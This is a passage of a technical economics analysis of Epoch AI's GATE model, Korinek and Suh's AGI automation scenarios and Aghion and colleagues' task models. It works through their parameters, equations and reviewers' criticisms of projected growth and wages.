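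GATE's φ_H applies to the growth rate and has the opposite sign from the φ in Davidson's 2021 report. Subtracting GATE's values from 1 converts them to Davidson's φ, giving returns to research of 0.92 for hardware and 0.68 for software. Software efficiency initially grows at 70% a year. Once it has risen tenfold, the same spending produces growth of about 25% a year, because ideas have become harder to find and software has covered one of the four powers of ten between its starting level and its limit, a 10,000-fold improvement.

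Epoch AI's current documentation implies higher values of φ. It lists the ratio of λ to GATE's own φ as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. With λ at 0.14, these ratios give φ = 0.97 for hardware and 0.89 for software in Davidson's terms. At the same tenfold point, software would still be growing at about 41% a year. The difference seems to arise because the paper calculates its φ from a λ of 0.4, before adjusting λ for the price of research. The difference matters because Epoch AI lists the returns to hardware and software research among the most important parameters.

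Buying chips quickly is expensive because the supply chain is hard to expand. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost:

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi\, a\, H}\left[\left(\frac{a\,q\,H}{Q} + 1\right)^{\chi} - 1\right]$$

Here I_Q is the planner's spending on chips, q is what those chips would cost if expansion were easy, and Q is the existing stock of compute. The adjustment time a is two years, and the exponent χ is 4, compared with 2 for ordinary capital.

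To see how steep this is, suppose existing chips can perform 10²⁸ operations a year, Epoch AI's figure for the start of 2025. Spending 200 billion dollars, roughly what AI firms spent in 2024, would then about double the stock in a year, after accounting for the 30% of chips that wear out. Spending 20 trillion dollars, a hundred times as much, would multiply the stock by a little under six.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

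The table lists the defaults and ranges that determine the automation path and the elasticity, along with the largest software improvement the model allows. The last column compares them with Epoch AI's documentation as it stood in early December 2026.

| Assumption | Default | Range in the paper | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution parameter (ρ) | −0.65 (σ = 0.61) | −5 to −0.2 (σ = 0.17 to 0.83) | Same |
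| Automated share at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | About 10%, no range |
| Effective FLOP for full automation | $10^{36.5}$ | $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ | Same |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Same |
| Maximum software improvement | 10,000-fold | 50-fold to $10^{8}$-fold | Same default, range 100-fold to $10^{12}$-fold |

The starting share comes mainly from world spending on computing. For full automation, Epoch AI uses an estimate by Cotra, who compared AI training with computation in the human brain and in evolution. The range, a factor of 100 million, comes from her distribution.

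The automated share stays at its starting value until training compute reaches a threshold, and then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until it reaches 1. The FLOP gap fraction determines where the threshold lies. At the start of 2025 the largest training run in the model is 5 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP, or $10^{25.7}$. That is 10.8 powers of ten short of full automation, and the FLOP gap is 55% of this distance, or 5.9 powers of ten. Automation therefore begins to rise near $10^{30.6}$, and along the straight part of the path

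$$f = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\log_{10} C - 30.56}{5.94}$$

where C is training compute. At $10^{33}$ the automated share is about 47%, and each further tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points.

Epoch AI's definition of the gap, like Davidson's, starts at 20% automation, whereas the formula starts it at 10%. The formula reaches 20% at about $10^{31.2}$. The remaining 80% of tasks then take 5.3 powers of ten, so GATE's automation is more gradual than Davidson's best guess of four. (One heading in the paper gives the gap fraction as 0.52 instead of 0.55, which would move the threshold by only a third of a power of ten.)

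However, automation starts much sooner than these figures suggest, because C is larger than the training run. An AI system can often do better if it computes for longer each time someone uses it, for example by producing many candidate solutions and picking the best. GATE allows up to 100,000 times more computation per use, and each 100-fold increase has the same effect as a 10-fold increase in training computation. C is therefore $10^{2.5}$, or about 316, times the largest training run. Automation begins to rise when the run reaches $10^{28.1}$, and every task becomes automatable at $10^{34}$.

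If the planner used all the AI chips that existed at the start of 2025 for training, they would reach $10^{28.1}$ in about 14 months, without new chips or better software. GATE treats training as one continuous run, so this computation accumulates.

This fits poorly with Epoch AI's reasoning for the gap fraction, which was that AI might automate substantially more tasks over the next decade, and that a decade of scaling at the current pace would add five powers of ten to the largest training run. That reasoning puts the threshold near $10^{30.5}$ but leaves out the extra computation per use. Including it cuts the distance to the threshold from almost five powers of ten to 2.4. Scaling at the current pace would then reach the threshold in about five years, or within a year or two if a planner moves the chips.

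The next table shows how the ranges change these milestones, with everything else at its default.

| Setting | FLOP gap (powers of ten) | Training run at which automation rises | Training run for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 5.9 | $10^{28.1}$ | $10^{34}$ |
| Full automation at $10^{33}$ | 4.0 | $10^{26.5}$ | $10^{30.5}$ |
| Full automation at $10^{41}$ | 8.4 | $10^{30.1}$ | $10^{38.5}$ |
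| Gap fraction 0.4 | 4.3 | $10^{29.7}$ | $10^{34}$ |
| Gap fraction 0.8 | 8.6 | Already passed in 2025 | $10^{34}$ |

The compute required for full automation affects the results most. With the default value, the largest training run has to grow by 8.3 powers of ten. Software can contribute at most four of these, hardware efficiency at most five, and shifting existing chips to training about two, so full automation is achievable. At the top of the range, the run has to grow by 12.8 powers of ten, and the planner would have to get several of these by building far more chips.

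### Digital workers

An automatable task still needs computing power to run the AI that does it. GATE counts this in digital workers, where one digital worker does as much of a task as one person. Tasks have an index i from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and the computation needed to run one digital worker for a year is

$$R_i = \max\left(1,\ \frac{C_i}{C_T}\right)^{2} \times 10^{15 + 9i}$$

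C_T is the largest training run and C_i is the training compute that task i requires. The first factor is the penalty for using a system with too little training and compensating with extra computation. The second factor is the minimum computation needed to perform the task. It ranges from 10¹⁵ operations a year, which Epoch AI bases on early software for recognising printed characters, to 10²⁴, somewhat above an estimate for the human brain.

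When the largest training run is $10^{30.5}$ effective FLOP, the automated share is 47%, but the hardest of those tasks call for a run of $10^{33}$. The penalty is that a digital worker doing them needs 100,000 times the minimum computation. If the economy had $10^{31}$ effective FLOP a year and spent all of it on the hardest 1% of automatable tasks, it would get about six million digital workers, while 1% of the human workforce is 36 million people. Once the largest training run reaches $10^{33}$, the same computation supports about 600 billion digital workers. The automated share in GATE is therefore the share of tasks that AI could do, and people may remain the cheaper choice for the newest of those tasks for some time.

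Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI published, asked for a better explanation of this trade-off. He noted that the largest AI models generally have the highest prices per piece of text processed, and asked whether they were supposed to be cheaper because they solve problems more directly. His question concerns one of GATE's largest and least obvious effects, since in this example the compute needed to run the AI falls 100,000-fold as training increases.

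### From tasks to output

Human and digital workers together supply the labour composite, T, which the production function raises to the power 0.65. Part of the output pays for more chips and research, which in turn raise output.

Machines can do the easiest tenth of tasks from the start, and the computation available in 2025 could run more than a trillion digital workers on those tasks, which is more than enough. Additional chips can therefore speed up growth only by helping to automate further tasks and then supplying digital workers for them. The table shows the output ceiling for T along the default path, as a multiple of its starting level.

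| Largest training run | Automated share (f) | Ceiling if displaced workers change tasks | Ceiling if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{28.1}$ | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| $10^{29.5}$ | 32% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| $10^{30.5}$ | 47% | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| $10^{31.5}$ | 62% | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| $10^{32.5}$ | 77% | 33 | 8.3 |
| $10^{33.5}$ | 92% | 540 | 45 |
| $10^{34}$ | 100% | None | None |

The automated share rises evenly with each power of ten, but the ceiling rises faster and faster. If workers can change tasks freely, raising automation from 32% to 47% roughly doubles the ceiling, while raising it from 77% to 92% multiplies it by 16. The elasticity, σ, also matters more when more tasks are automated. Moving σ across its whole range changes the ceiling from 1.9 to 24 times its starting level at 47% automation, and from about 20 to almost three million times at 92%.

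For growth to continue at 30%, the planner must also be willing to invest enough in ordinary capital. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. GATE uses a discount rate of 5% and a default risk aversion of 1.45, which here also measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With these values, capital has to earn 5% plus 1.45 times the growth rate of consumption per person, or about 49% a year at 30% growth. Each dollar of ordinary capital would then have to support about $1.60 of output a year, compared with $0.24 today. The existing capital stock could do that only if T were about 17 times larger. With free movement of workers, the ceiling reaches that level when machines can do about 70% of tasks. Adjustment costs, which this estimate leaves out, would push the figure higher.

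Sustained explosive growth therefore comes late on GATE's path. A short burst requires much less automation. If capital stays the same, output rises by 23% when T rises by about 37%. The ceiling allows that increase once the automated share has risen from 10% to 21%, which takes about five times the threshold level of training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude above it).

### The headline results

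When Epoch AI announced *GATE* in March 2025, it reported that growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%. Only the upper half of this range counts as explosive. The acceleration takes about a decade. The announcement does not link either end of the range to particular settings. Part of the range may reflect different stages of the same run, since growth speeds up as automation advances.

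Investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its current level. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this result unrealistic. It also reports that within two decades the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks, even with conservative settings such as modest returns to hardware and software research.

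Two economists outside Epoch AI, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, report on their podcast (*Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*) that world output grows by 23% in 2027 in GATE's default run. Both put the chance of this at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that housing, medicine and politics could adjust in two years. Benzell added that growth of that size would need large gains across the whole world economy, including among people who mine ore by hand in sub-Saharan Africa.

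The calculations above help explain GATE's figure of 23% growth in 2027. The planner can reach the automation threshold in little more than a year using existing chips. About ten percentage points of further automation are then enough to produce that growth, provided there are enough digital workers for the new tasks. The figure therefore depends far more on where the threshold lies than on the elasticity between tasks. Without the extra computation per use, the largest training run would have to grow by nearly five orders of magnitude before automation rose at all, and growth in 2027 would presumably be much lower.

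Epoch AI says the model's outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's forecasts. It also explains that investment early in a run can differ greatly from today's, because the planner makes the best possible choices from the first year.

### What the planner knows

By default, the planner knows exactly how much compute each task will need and that AI will eventually do all of them. That certainty explains why it spends so much so early. As calculated above, spending 20 trillion dollars a year on chips instead of 200 billion makes the stock grow about sixfold in a year instead of twofold. The resulting stock is about three times as large, which adds about seven percentage points of automation once training passes the threshold. Investors who weren't sure that automation would continue would be unlikely to give up almost a fifth of world output for that gain.

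An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. Users choose several possible limits on automation and assign each a probability, and the planner rules out each lower limit once the automated share passes it. Uncertainty and risk aversion reduce investment. The paper and the documentation differ on how the planner revises these probabilities. In the documentation's example, the planner starts with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, 30% that it stops at four-fifths and 20% that it reaches all of them. Once automation passes one-half, the documentation's rule splits the discarded 50% evenly between the other two limits, giving 55% and 45%. The paper's rule keeps those two probabilities in proportion, which would give 60% and 40%.

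The planner also considers everyone who benefits from research, while a company considers only its own profit. Golub noted that the planner's choices would otherwise match those of a competitive economy with sufficiently complete markets. He suggested adding taxes and subsidies to see how they change the path. He also questioned whether companies do too little AI research, since they don't bear all the risks they create.

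GATE's second optional setting reduces the benefit of research that the planner takes into account, by default dividing research spending by eight. Because λ is 0.14, this directly slows hardware and software progress by only about a quarter at any given level of spending, though it may affect the planner's choices more.

### Workers, robots and tasks that stay human

By default, GATE assumes that workers can move freely between tasks. Epoch AI finds that this assumption typically has only a modest effect on the path of output growth, even though the output ceiling at 92% automation is 12 times higher with free movement than without it. These findings are consistent if automation keeps advancing, because the economy without free movement reaches any given ceiling only a little later, and the ceiling disappears in both cases once machines can do every task. Free movement would matter much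 more if automation stopped partway.

The paper requires the planner to consider at least one path that reaches full automation, but the current documentation lets users limit automation to, for example, 80% of tasks. Epoch AI says results up to that point are generally similar as long as the limit is high enough. The ceilings on T support this. With 80% of tasks automated and free movement of workers, T can rise about 46-fold, enough for more than 14 years of 30% growth if capital grows as fast. Without free movement, T can rise tenfold, enough for almost nine years.

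It is less clear whether computing power alone can get the economy to 80%. Epoch AI concedes that GATE treats software running on chips as a perfect substitute for people in every task, although physical work would also need robots. The model also leaves out training data and limits on how fast data can move between chips. The limits on data speed may severely restrict training runs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP. Full automation needs a training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP, which would take 10³⁰ actual FLOP even if software reached its maximum 10,000-fold improvement. The default path could therefore run into the data-speed limit before machines could do every task.

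Golub raised the possibility that AI will create new tasks for people, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. In GATE the set of tasks never changes, so the automated share can only rise. New human tasks would lower that share and could postpone full automation indefinitely. Epoch AI lists the fixed set of tasks among the model's limitations and hopes to address it in later versions.

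### One elasticity for every task

GATE uses the same elasticity of substitution, σ, for every pair of tasks and holds it constant. Benzell objected that this requires an elasticity between trimming a hedge and driving a bus, which he wouldn't know how to begin estimating. Some tasks are closer to substitutes, like a podcast and its transcript, and others are strict complements, like washing hair and cutting it. Fradkin added that automating a task can change very little. Software now produces most of the transcript for their podcast, but without it they would probably not publish one.

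Golub worried that σ might change as AI improves. AI that does routine work can make experienced professionals more valuable, and more capable AI might later supervise or replace them. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions could depend on such changes. If σ fell late in the process, the effect would be large, because the ceiling is most sensitive to σ at that stage. Epoch AI agrees that the real relationship is probably richer and likely to change over time, but GATE has no setting for this.

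Golub's only real disagreement was with describing labour as something the economy accumulates. He argued that a digital worker is a program someone can switch on or off, and that the economy instead accumulates ideas, software and specialised machines. GATE's equations already work this way, since the planner invests in chips and algorithms and then runs digital workers on them. His objection would change how Epoch AI describes the model more than the growth rates it produces.

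### Research that AI does not speed up

Some of GATE's assumptions slow growth. The only technologies that improve in the model are AI hardware and software, so if automation stopped for good, long-run growth would fall to the growth rate of the workforce, 0.25% a year, compared with 3% today. AI also does no general research, which is the main route to explosive growth in Davidson's 2021 report. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may make its estimates too conservative. It left general research out partly because including it would often make growth accelerate without limit, which makes the planner's problem very hard to solve.

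In *Comments from Ryan*, another review that Epoch AI published, Greenblatt argued that GATE in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people at research. Such AI might also speed up the construction of chip factories, which GATE's adjustment costs make expensive. He reported that GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation, but he had spent only about three hours on the review and wasn't certain how the model handled some of these points. Davidson's results suggest that the omission matters, since his estimate fell from 12 years to about five when he let AI share the work of research and production.

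Greenblatt finds GATE too slow, while Benzell and Fradkin find its default run far too fast. Both could be right, because they are mostly talking about different periods. The 23% growth in 2027 depends on how soon automation can begin, while Greenblatt's objection matters more later, once AI can do a large share of research.

GATE is also least reliable in the late stage. Epoch AI warns that the model's predictions are probably poor near full automation and afterwards. For example, once machines can do every task, the planner stops training AI, because GATE has no tasks beyond those that people can do. Its solutions can also contain numerical errors, so Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. Growth is fastest as automation nears completion, so the 60% end of the announced range deserves less confidence than the 6% end.

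## What do Korinek and Suh assume in their scenarios for artificial general intelligence?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume a pace of automation and work out what follows for output and wages, whereas in GATE the pace depends on how much a planner invests in computing. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can, which means full automation. In their main simulations they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.5. The automated share of tasks (f) reaches 100% in both of their AGI scenarios, after 20 years in one and five in the other. Growth in both settles at 18% a year, which is about nine times the rate in their business-as-usual scenario but still short of explosive.

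### Tasks ranked by complexity

Korinek and Suh divide work into what they call atomistic tasks, which are far smaller than the tasks in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, breaks down into recalling a theory, putting a lecture in order, reading students' faces and many other steps. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the computing power a machine needs to carry out the task. (GATE ranks tasks mainly by the computing power needed to train the AI.)

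Korinek and Suh assume that an automation index, which marks the most complex task machines can do, grows exponentially, as computing power has. Tasks below the index are automated, so the automated share at any date depends on how fast the index grows and how human tasks are spread across levels of complexity.

Korinek and Suh consider two kinds of spread. In the first, complexity has no upper limit, and the number of tasks thins out along a Pareto tail, a distribution in which very complex tasks are rare but never run out. Machines then take over a constant fraction m of the remaining tasks each year, as in the simplest case of Aghion and colleagues. In the second, complexity has a maximum, because the human brain has finite computing capacity, and the index passes that maximum on a known date. (Korinek and Suh write Φ for f and λg for m. Their ρ is the discount rate, not the substitution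 parameter.)

Korinek and Suh assume that the set of tasks never changes. They grant that innovation creates new jobs, but argue that these jobs only recombine old atomistic tasks. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for instance, combines defining a goal, drafting, reading and evaluating. This argument addresses the worry about new human tasks more directly than GATE does, but it works only if tasks are as small as they suppose.

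### The production function

Output follows the constant-elasticity formula. Every task has the same weight, workers move freely between tasks, and on an automated task one unit of capital does the same work as one unit of labour. Adding up the tasks gives

$$Y = A\left[f^{1/\sigma}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-f)^{1/\sigma}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where A is productivity, K is capital and L is labour. With σ at 0.5 this simplifies to

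$$Y = \frac{A}{f^2/K + (1-f)^2/L}$$

The formula holds as long as each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labour, which is true when f is below K/(K + L), whatever the value of σ. Above that threshold, labour is no longer scarce. Some people go back to working alongside machines on automated tasks, output becomes A(K + L), and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

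| Assumption | Value | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | 0.5 | Standard in the literature |
| Productivity (A) | 0.5, constant | Standard in the literature |
| Depreciation | 10% a year | Standard in the literature |
| Discount rate | 4% a year | Standard in the literature |
| Risk aversion | 2 | Standard in the literature |
| Labour (L) | 1, constant | Normalisation |
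| Automated share at the start | 60.8% | Chosen with K to give labour 66% of income |
| Capital at the start (K) | 4.6 | Chosen with f to give labour 66% of income |
| Tasks automated in business as usual (m) | 1% of the remainder a year | None stated, but output then grows at about 2% |
| Years to full automation | 20 or 5 | Range given by Geoffrey Hinton |

Capital's share of income results from these choices. It starts at 34% and changes as automation proceeds. Korinek and Suh intend the capital stock to start at its steady state, but it starts slightly lower. The initial stock of 4.6 earns 16% a year, while the steady state would be a stock of about 5.1 earning 14%.

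Korinek and Suh cite no particular study for σ. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 again and traces it to Humlum's 2019 estimate across three broad groups of occupations. Each group contains a huge number of atomistic tasks, so the estimate is little evidence of how easily one atomistic task can replace another.

Korinek and Suh assume in their main simulations that productivity grows only through automation. Households choose how much to save by weighing consumption now against consumption later, as GATE's planner does. They save more when capital earns more, and their consumption grows at half the difference between the return on capital and 14% (depreciation plus the discount rate). Once labour is no longer scarce, capital earns A, or 50%, so consumption grows at (0.50 − 0.14)/2, or 18% a year. Output and capital growth converge to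 the same rate, and households end up saving 56% of output.

### The scenarios

Task complexity has no upper limit in the business-as-usual scenario, while the two AGI scenarios set a maximum and assume that the automated share of tasks rises linearly to 100%. The dates in the AGI scenarios come from Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in May 2023 that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years. The table applies these assumptions to the starting share of 60.8%.

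| Year | Business as usual | AGI in 20 years | AGI in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 3 | 62% | 67% | 84% |
| 5 | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| 10 | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| 15 | 66% | 90% | 100% |
| 20 | 68% | 100% | 100% |

If the share of automated tasks rises in a straight line, machines take over a growing fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In the 20-year scenario, that fraction is 5% at the start, 10% after ten years and 20% after 15. In the five-year scenario, it is 20% in the first year.

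Korinek and Suh report growth of about 2% in business as usual and 18% in the long run after AGI, and they describe the wage paths in words and charts. The other figures in the next table are approximate solutions of their equations, using their parameter values. Growth rates are continuously compounded, so 18% growth raises output by about 20% after a year. The 30% annual threshold for explosive growth is equivalent to a continuously compounded rate of 26%.

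| Scenario | Growth at the start | Peak growth | Long-run growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1.6% | 2% | 2% | Rise by just over 1% a year at first, later by 2% |
| AGI in 20 years | 5% | 19%, around year 17 | 18% | Rise about 30% by year 13, then fall to 36% of their starting level before year 19 |
| AGI in 5 years | 19% | 22%, in year 3 | 18% | Fall from the start, to 36% of their starting level in year 4 |

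Korinek and Suh call their fourth scenario a bout of automation. Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but humans keep an unbounded tail of them, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. The automated share is a weighted average of the business-as-usual path and an AGI path. Korinek and Suh list no value for the weight, so we cannot reconstruct the scenario's growth path in the same way. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year scenario, then recover around year 9, when the economy has accumulated enough capital to make labour scarce again. The remaining tail shrinks by 1% a year, so by the formula m/(1 − σ) growth must eventually return to about 2%.

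The four scenarios differ in the path of f, and above all in whether it reaches 1. None of them depends on an unusual elasticity.

### The race between automation and capital

If machines could do every task from tomorrow while capital stayed at 4.6, output would rise from 2.14 to 2.80, or by 31%. Any further increase would have to come from building more machines. Automation alone raises output little in this model because it spreads the same capital over more tasks, and households need years to save enough for the machines that full automation can use.

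Wages depend on whether automation or capital accumulation moves faster. Automation helps workers by making the economy more productive, but hurts them by crowding them into fewer tasks. Because tasks are complements, each extra unit of labour on the same task adds less value. For a given stock of capital, wages therefore rise at first and then fall as the automated share of tasks grows. Korinek and Suh give the example of an economy with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2. Wages there rise steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before the share reaches 91%.

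With the values used in the simulations, wages peak at an automated share of 58%. The economy starts at 61%, slightly past the peak, so further automation lowers wages unless capital grows. To keep wages steady at the start, capital has to grow by about 1% for each percentage point of tasks automated. The 20-year scenario automates two points a year, and capital grows roughly fast enough to do this. The five-year scenario automates nearly eight points a year, while capital grows by only about 5%.

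This also explains why wages can collapse before full automation. They reach their floor when f, the share of tasks automated, passes K/(K + L), which is below 1. This threshold is 82% at the starting capital stock. Saving raises it to about 89% in the five-year scenario and 97% in the 20-year one, but f still passes it before all tasks are automated.

For the unbounded case, Korinek and Suh derive the long-run outcome at each pace of automation. The 18% in these results is the rate at which capital can grow once labour is no longer scarce.

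- If m is below 18% × (1 − σ), which is 9% when σ is 0.5, automation is the bottleneck. Output and wages both grow at m/(1 − σ).
- If m is between 9% and 18%, capital is the bottleneck. Output grows at 18%, and wages grow at (18% − m)/σ.
- If m is above 18%, automation outruns capital, and wages fall to what a unit of capital earns.

These thresholds specify how large m can be relative to investment, which Aghion and colleagues left open. Raising the elasticity σ increases growth in the first case, but the thresholds also cap long-run growth at 18%, whatever the value of σ.

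In the middle case, Korinek and Suh mistakenly state that labour's share of income goes to 100%. Their growth rates imply that it goes to zero, because wages grow more slowly than output. With m at 12%, for example, wages grow at 12% and output at 18%.

A second problem is that Korinek and Suh fix the saving rate at 56% for their long-run results, which is the rate households would choose in an economy growing at 18%. In the business-as-usual scenario, no household would save that much, because there would be so many machines that each would earn about 9% of its value a year and lose 10% to depreciation. If households choose their own saving rate, the thresholds stay the same, but labour's long-run share in this scenario falls to about 40%, compared with 57% under the fixed rate. The decline is slow, and labour still gets about 60% after 20 years.

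### When research is automated too

Korinek and Suh then let productivity, A, grow through research, and let machines take over research tasks as well as production tasks. To keep the problem tractable they set σ at 1. Output goes to infinity in finite time once

$$\frac{f_R}{1-f} > 1-\phi$$

where f_R is the automated share of research tasks and φ is the returns to research. This is the condition from Davidson's 2021 report, without land and with automated shares in place of capital shares. If φ is −2 and machines do the same share of tasks in research as in production, the threshold is again 75%. If machines did only 20% of research, they would need to do 93% of production tasks.

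Korinek and Suh prove that enough automation of production always triggers the explosion, however fast ideas get harder to find, but the proof relies on σ being 1, where output has no ceiling under partial automation. With σ at 0.5, as in their other scenarios, and some tasks left to people, output can rise only in proportion to A. Growth then accelerates only if f_R is greater than 1 − φ. When φ is −2, f_R would have to exceed 3, which is impossible because it cannot exceed 1. For complementary tasks, the explosion therefore needs either full automation or much better returns to research than the average that Bloom and colleagues estimated. Korinek and Suh also simulate the extension with an elasticity other than 1 and households that choose their saving, and output goes to infinity shortly after year 10.

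In this extension, a worker can always earn at least what a unit of capital earns, which is A. If A grows without limit, so do wages, even after labour is no longer scarce.

### When something cannot be reproduced

The opposite extension adds a factor in fixed supply, such as minerals, land or energy. It enters in Cobb-Douglas form with a 10% share of income, and A is constant again. Each additional machine has less of the fixed factor to work with, so the return on capital falls as the economy grows. When the return reaches 14%, households stop adding to the capital stock and growth ends. This also hurts wages, because f keeps growing after capital stops, so automation eventually outpaces capital even if some tasks always remain for humans.

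Long-run growth is therefore zero, but growth slows long before it stops. If labour and the fixed factor are each set to 1 unit, consumption grows at about 11% a year when capital and labour total 9 units, 7% when they total 100, and 4% when they total 1,000. Capital stops growing at around 118,000 units, when output is roughly 10,000 times its starting level. A fixed factor that earns a tenth of income thus removes more than a third of the growth that AGI would otherwise bring at the outset, and this early loss matters much more than the final ceiling.

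Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which a constant fraction of tasks is automated each year. Wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The values used elsewhere cannot produce those dates. At 1% a year, machines would do only 69% of tasks after 25 years, and labour would still be scarce unless the economy had lost about half its capital. The simulation presumably assumes faster automation.

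Korinek and Suh expect automated research to speed up growth and fixed factors to eventually hold it back, but they do not model the two effects together. Davidson's conditions suggest that under full automation the effect of research would outweigh that of fixed factors, even with φ at −2, as long as fixed factors' share of income stays at about a tenth.

### Choosing to automate more slowly

A government might also hold automation back. Korinek and Suh give the example of what they call nostalgic jobs, such as priest, judge or lawmaker, which people may want to keep human even when machines could do them. They find that wages grow fastest, at 18%, when 9% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, which is the boundary between the first two cases above.

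In the 20-year scenario, a government with this aim would not interfere with automation until year 14 and would then slow it down. At first this reduces output only slightly. Eventually the economy produces a very small fraction of what it would have produced without the slowdown, because its growth rate takes so long to approach the same 18%.

In another extension, capital cannot move from one task to another. In the main model, existing machines spread immediately across newly automated tasks. If those tasks need computing hardware that hasn't been built yet, people keep doing them for a while even though the tasks could be automated. Growth after a sudden advance in AI would then start more slowly than in the five-year scenario, where output grows at 19% from the outset.

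### Proofs and chosen numbers

Korinek and Suh prove that full automation brings wages down to the return on capital, however much households save. They also prove that labour can stop being scarce before full automation, and that wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough. These results require σ to be below 1, but not to equal 0.5. They also require that a unit of capital can perfectly replace a unit of labour on every automated task, and that workers can move between tasks without cost.

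The 18% depends on A, depreciation, the discount rate and risk aversion, but not on σ or the date of AGI.

| Change to one value | Long-run growth after AGI |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| A of 0.25 | 5.5% |
| A of 0.66 | 26%, the explosive threshold |
| Risk aversion of 1.45, as in GATE | 25% |
| Risk aversion of 1 | 36% |

The value of A deserves the most scrutiny. By the rough estimate used for GATE, a unit of capital in the world economy yields about 0.25 units of output a year. In Korinek and Suh's model, it yields 0.46 at the start and 0.5 after full automation. If machines that did all the work yielded no more than today's capital, AGI would bring growth of 5.5% instead of 18%. Better machines could justify a higher A, but Korinek and Suh hold A constant, and their only defense of it is that it is standard.

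The size of the wage collapse also depends on A, the wage that remains afterward. The model determines only that wages fall, not by how much.

The scenarios changed somewhat between versions. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an International Monetary Fund article based on an earlier draft, presents business as usual and the two AGI scenarios but omits the bout of automation. Korinek gives each of the three a probability above 10% and calls the results an illustration of possibilities. By October 2024 he had shortened the fast scenario to three to five years, according to his slides for a talk at the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (JVI, 2024).

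In the 2023 article, Korinek also writes that wages rise at first in all three scenarios. With the 2024 values, wages rise at first in the business-as-usual and 20-year AGI scenarios, but fall from the start in the five-year scenario.

In the abstracts of the 2024 versions, Korinek and Suh give different conditions for wages to keep rising. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, while in other versions they require the tail of complex tasks to be thick enough. The two conditions are closely related, because m is the growth rate of the automation index multiplied by a number that is smaller when the tail is thicker. Both a thick tail and slow progress in computing therefore keep m low.

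## What do economists' reviews conclude about substitution and automation?

Korinek and Suh chose an elasticity and an automation path, then calculated growth. Most economists who have surveyed the subject more broadly instead work out which values of σ (the elasticity of substitution between tasks) and f (the automated share) would make growth explosive, and leave readers to judge how likely those values are. Only one of the five most relevant works gives a probability.

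### Essential but hard to improve

Aghion and colleagues wanted a model of AI that also fits the past. Machines have been taking over work for at least 200 years, yet US growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly steady for most of the twentieth century. The simplest task model, Joseph Zeira's from 1998, cannot reproduce this. Its elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so every round of automation should have permanently raised both growth and capital's share.

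They solve this by setting σ below 1, so that growth depends on work that is essential and hard to improve. They build on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that an industry's share of the economy often shrinks when its productivity grows fast. Benjamin Jones illustrated this with farming.

Two forces therefore act on capital's share. Automation raises it by giving machines more tasks, and capital accumulation lowers it by making those tasks cheap:

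$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do half of all tasks, and there are two units of capital per worker. Capital then earns a third of income. If the automated share rises to 60%, capital per worker has to rise from 2 to 4.5 to keep capital's share at a third.

In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth settles at 2%. Capital's share levels off at about a third, even though machines eventually do almost all tasks. The share stays this low only because growth is slow. In the model's units, with σ at 0.5, capital's long-run share equals growth plus depreciation, divided by the saving rate. If saving is 21% and depreciation is 5%, the share is 33% at 2% growth and 71% at 10% growth. At 16% growth, the share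 reaches 100% and labour is no longer the bottleneck.

The simulation also assumes that automation is the only form of technical progress. Aghion and colleagues call this a shortcoming, since machines that already do a task keep getting better at it. When the researchers add other progress of 2% a year and choose the pace of automation that keeps capital's share constant, growth accelerates for 150 years. If capital grew as fast as output, growth would be 2%/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks machines do. Growth would then be 4% when machines do half the tasks and 10% when they do 80%.

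To get closer to the US record, they alternate 30 years of automation with 30 years of none, though they describe the resemblance as superficial. The exercise shows that an elasticity below 1 is compatible with a long history of automation and steady growth. We learn much less from it about the path of f, because they had to choose that path to get the result.

### What a singularity would take

Aghion and colleagues distinguish growth that speeds up without limit from a singularity, where output becomes infinite by a finite date. Full automation of goods production gives accelerating growth if technology keeps improving. Full automation of research can give a singularity if φ, the returns to research, is above zero. Partial automation is enough only in their Cobb-Douglas example, where σ is 1.

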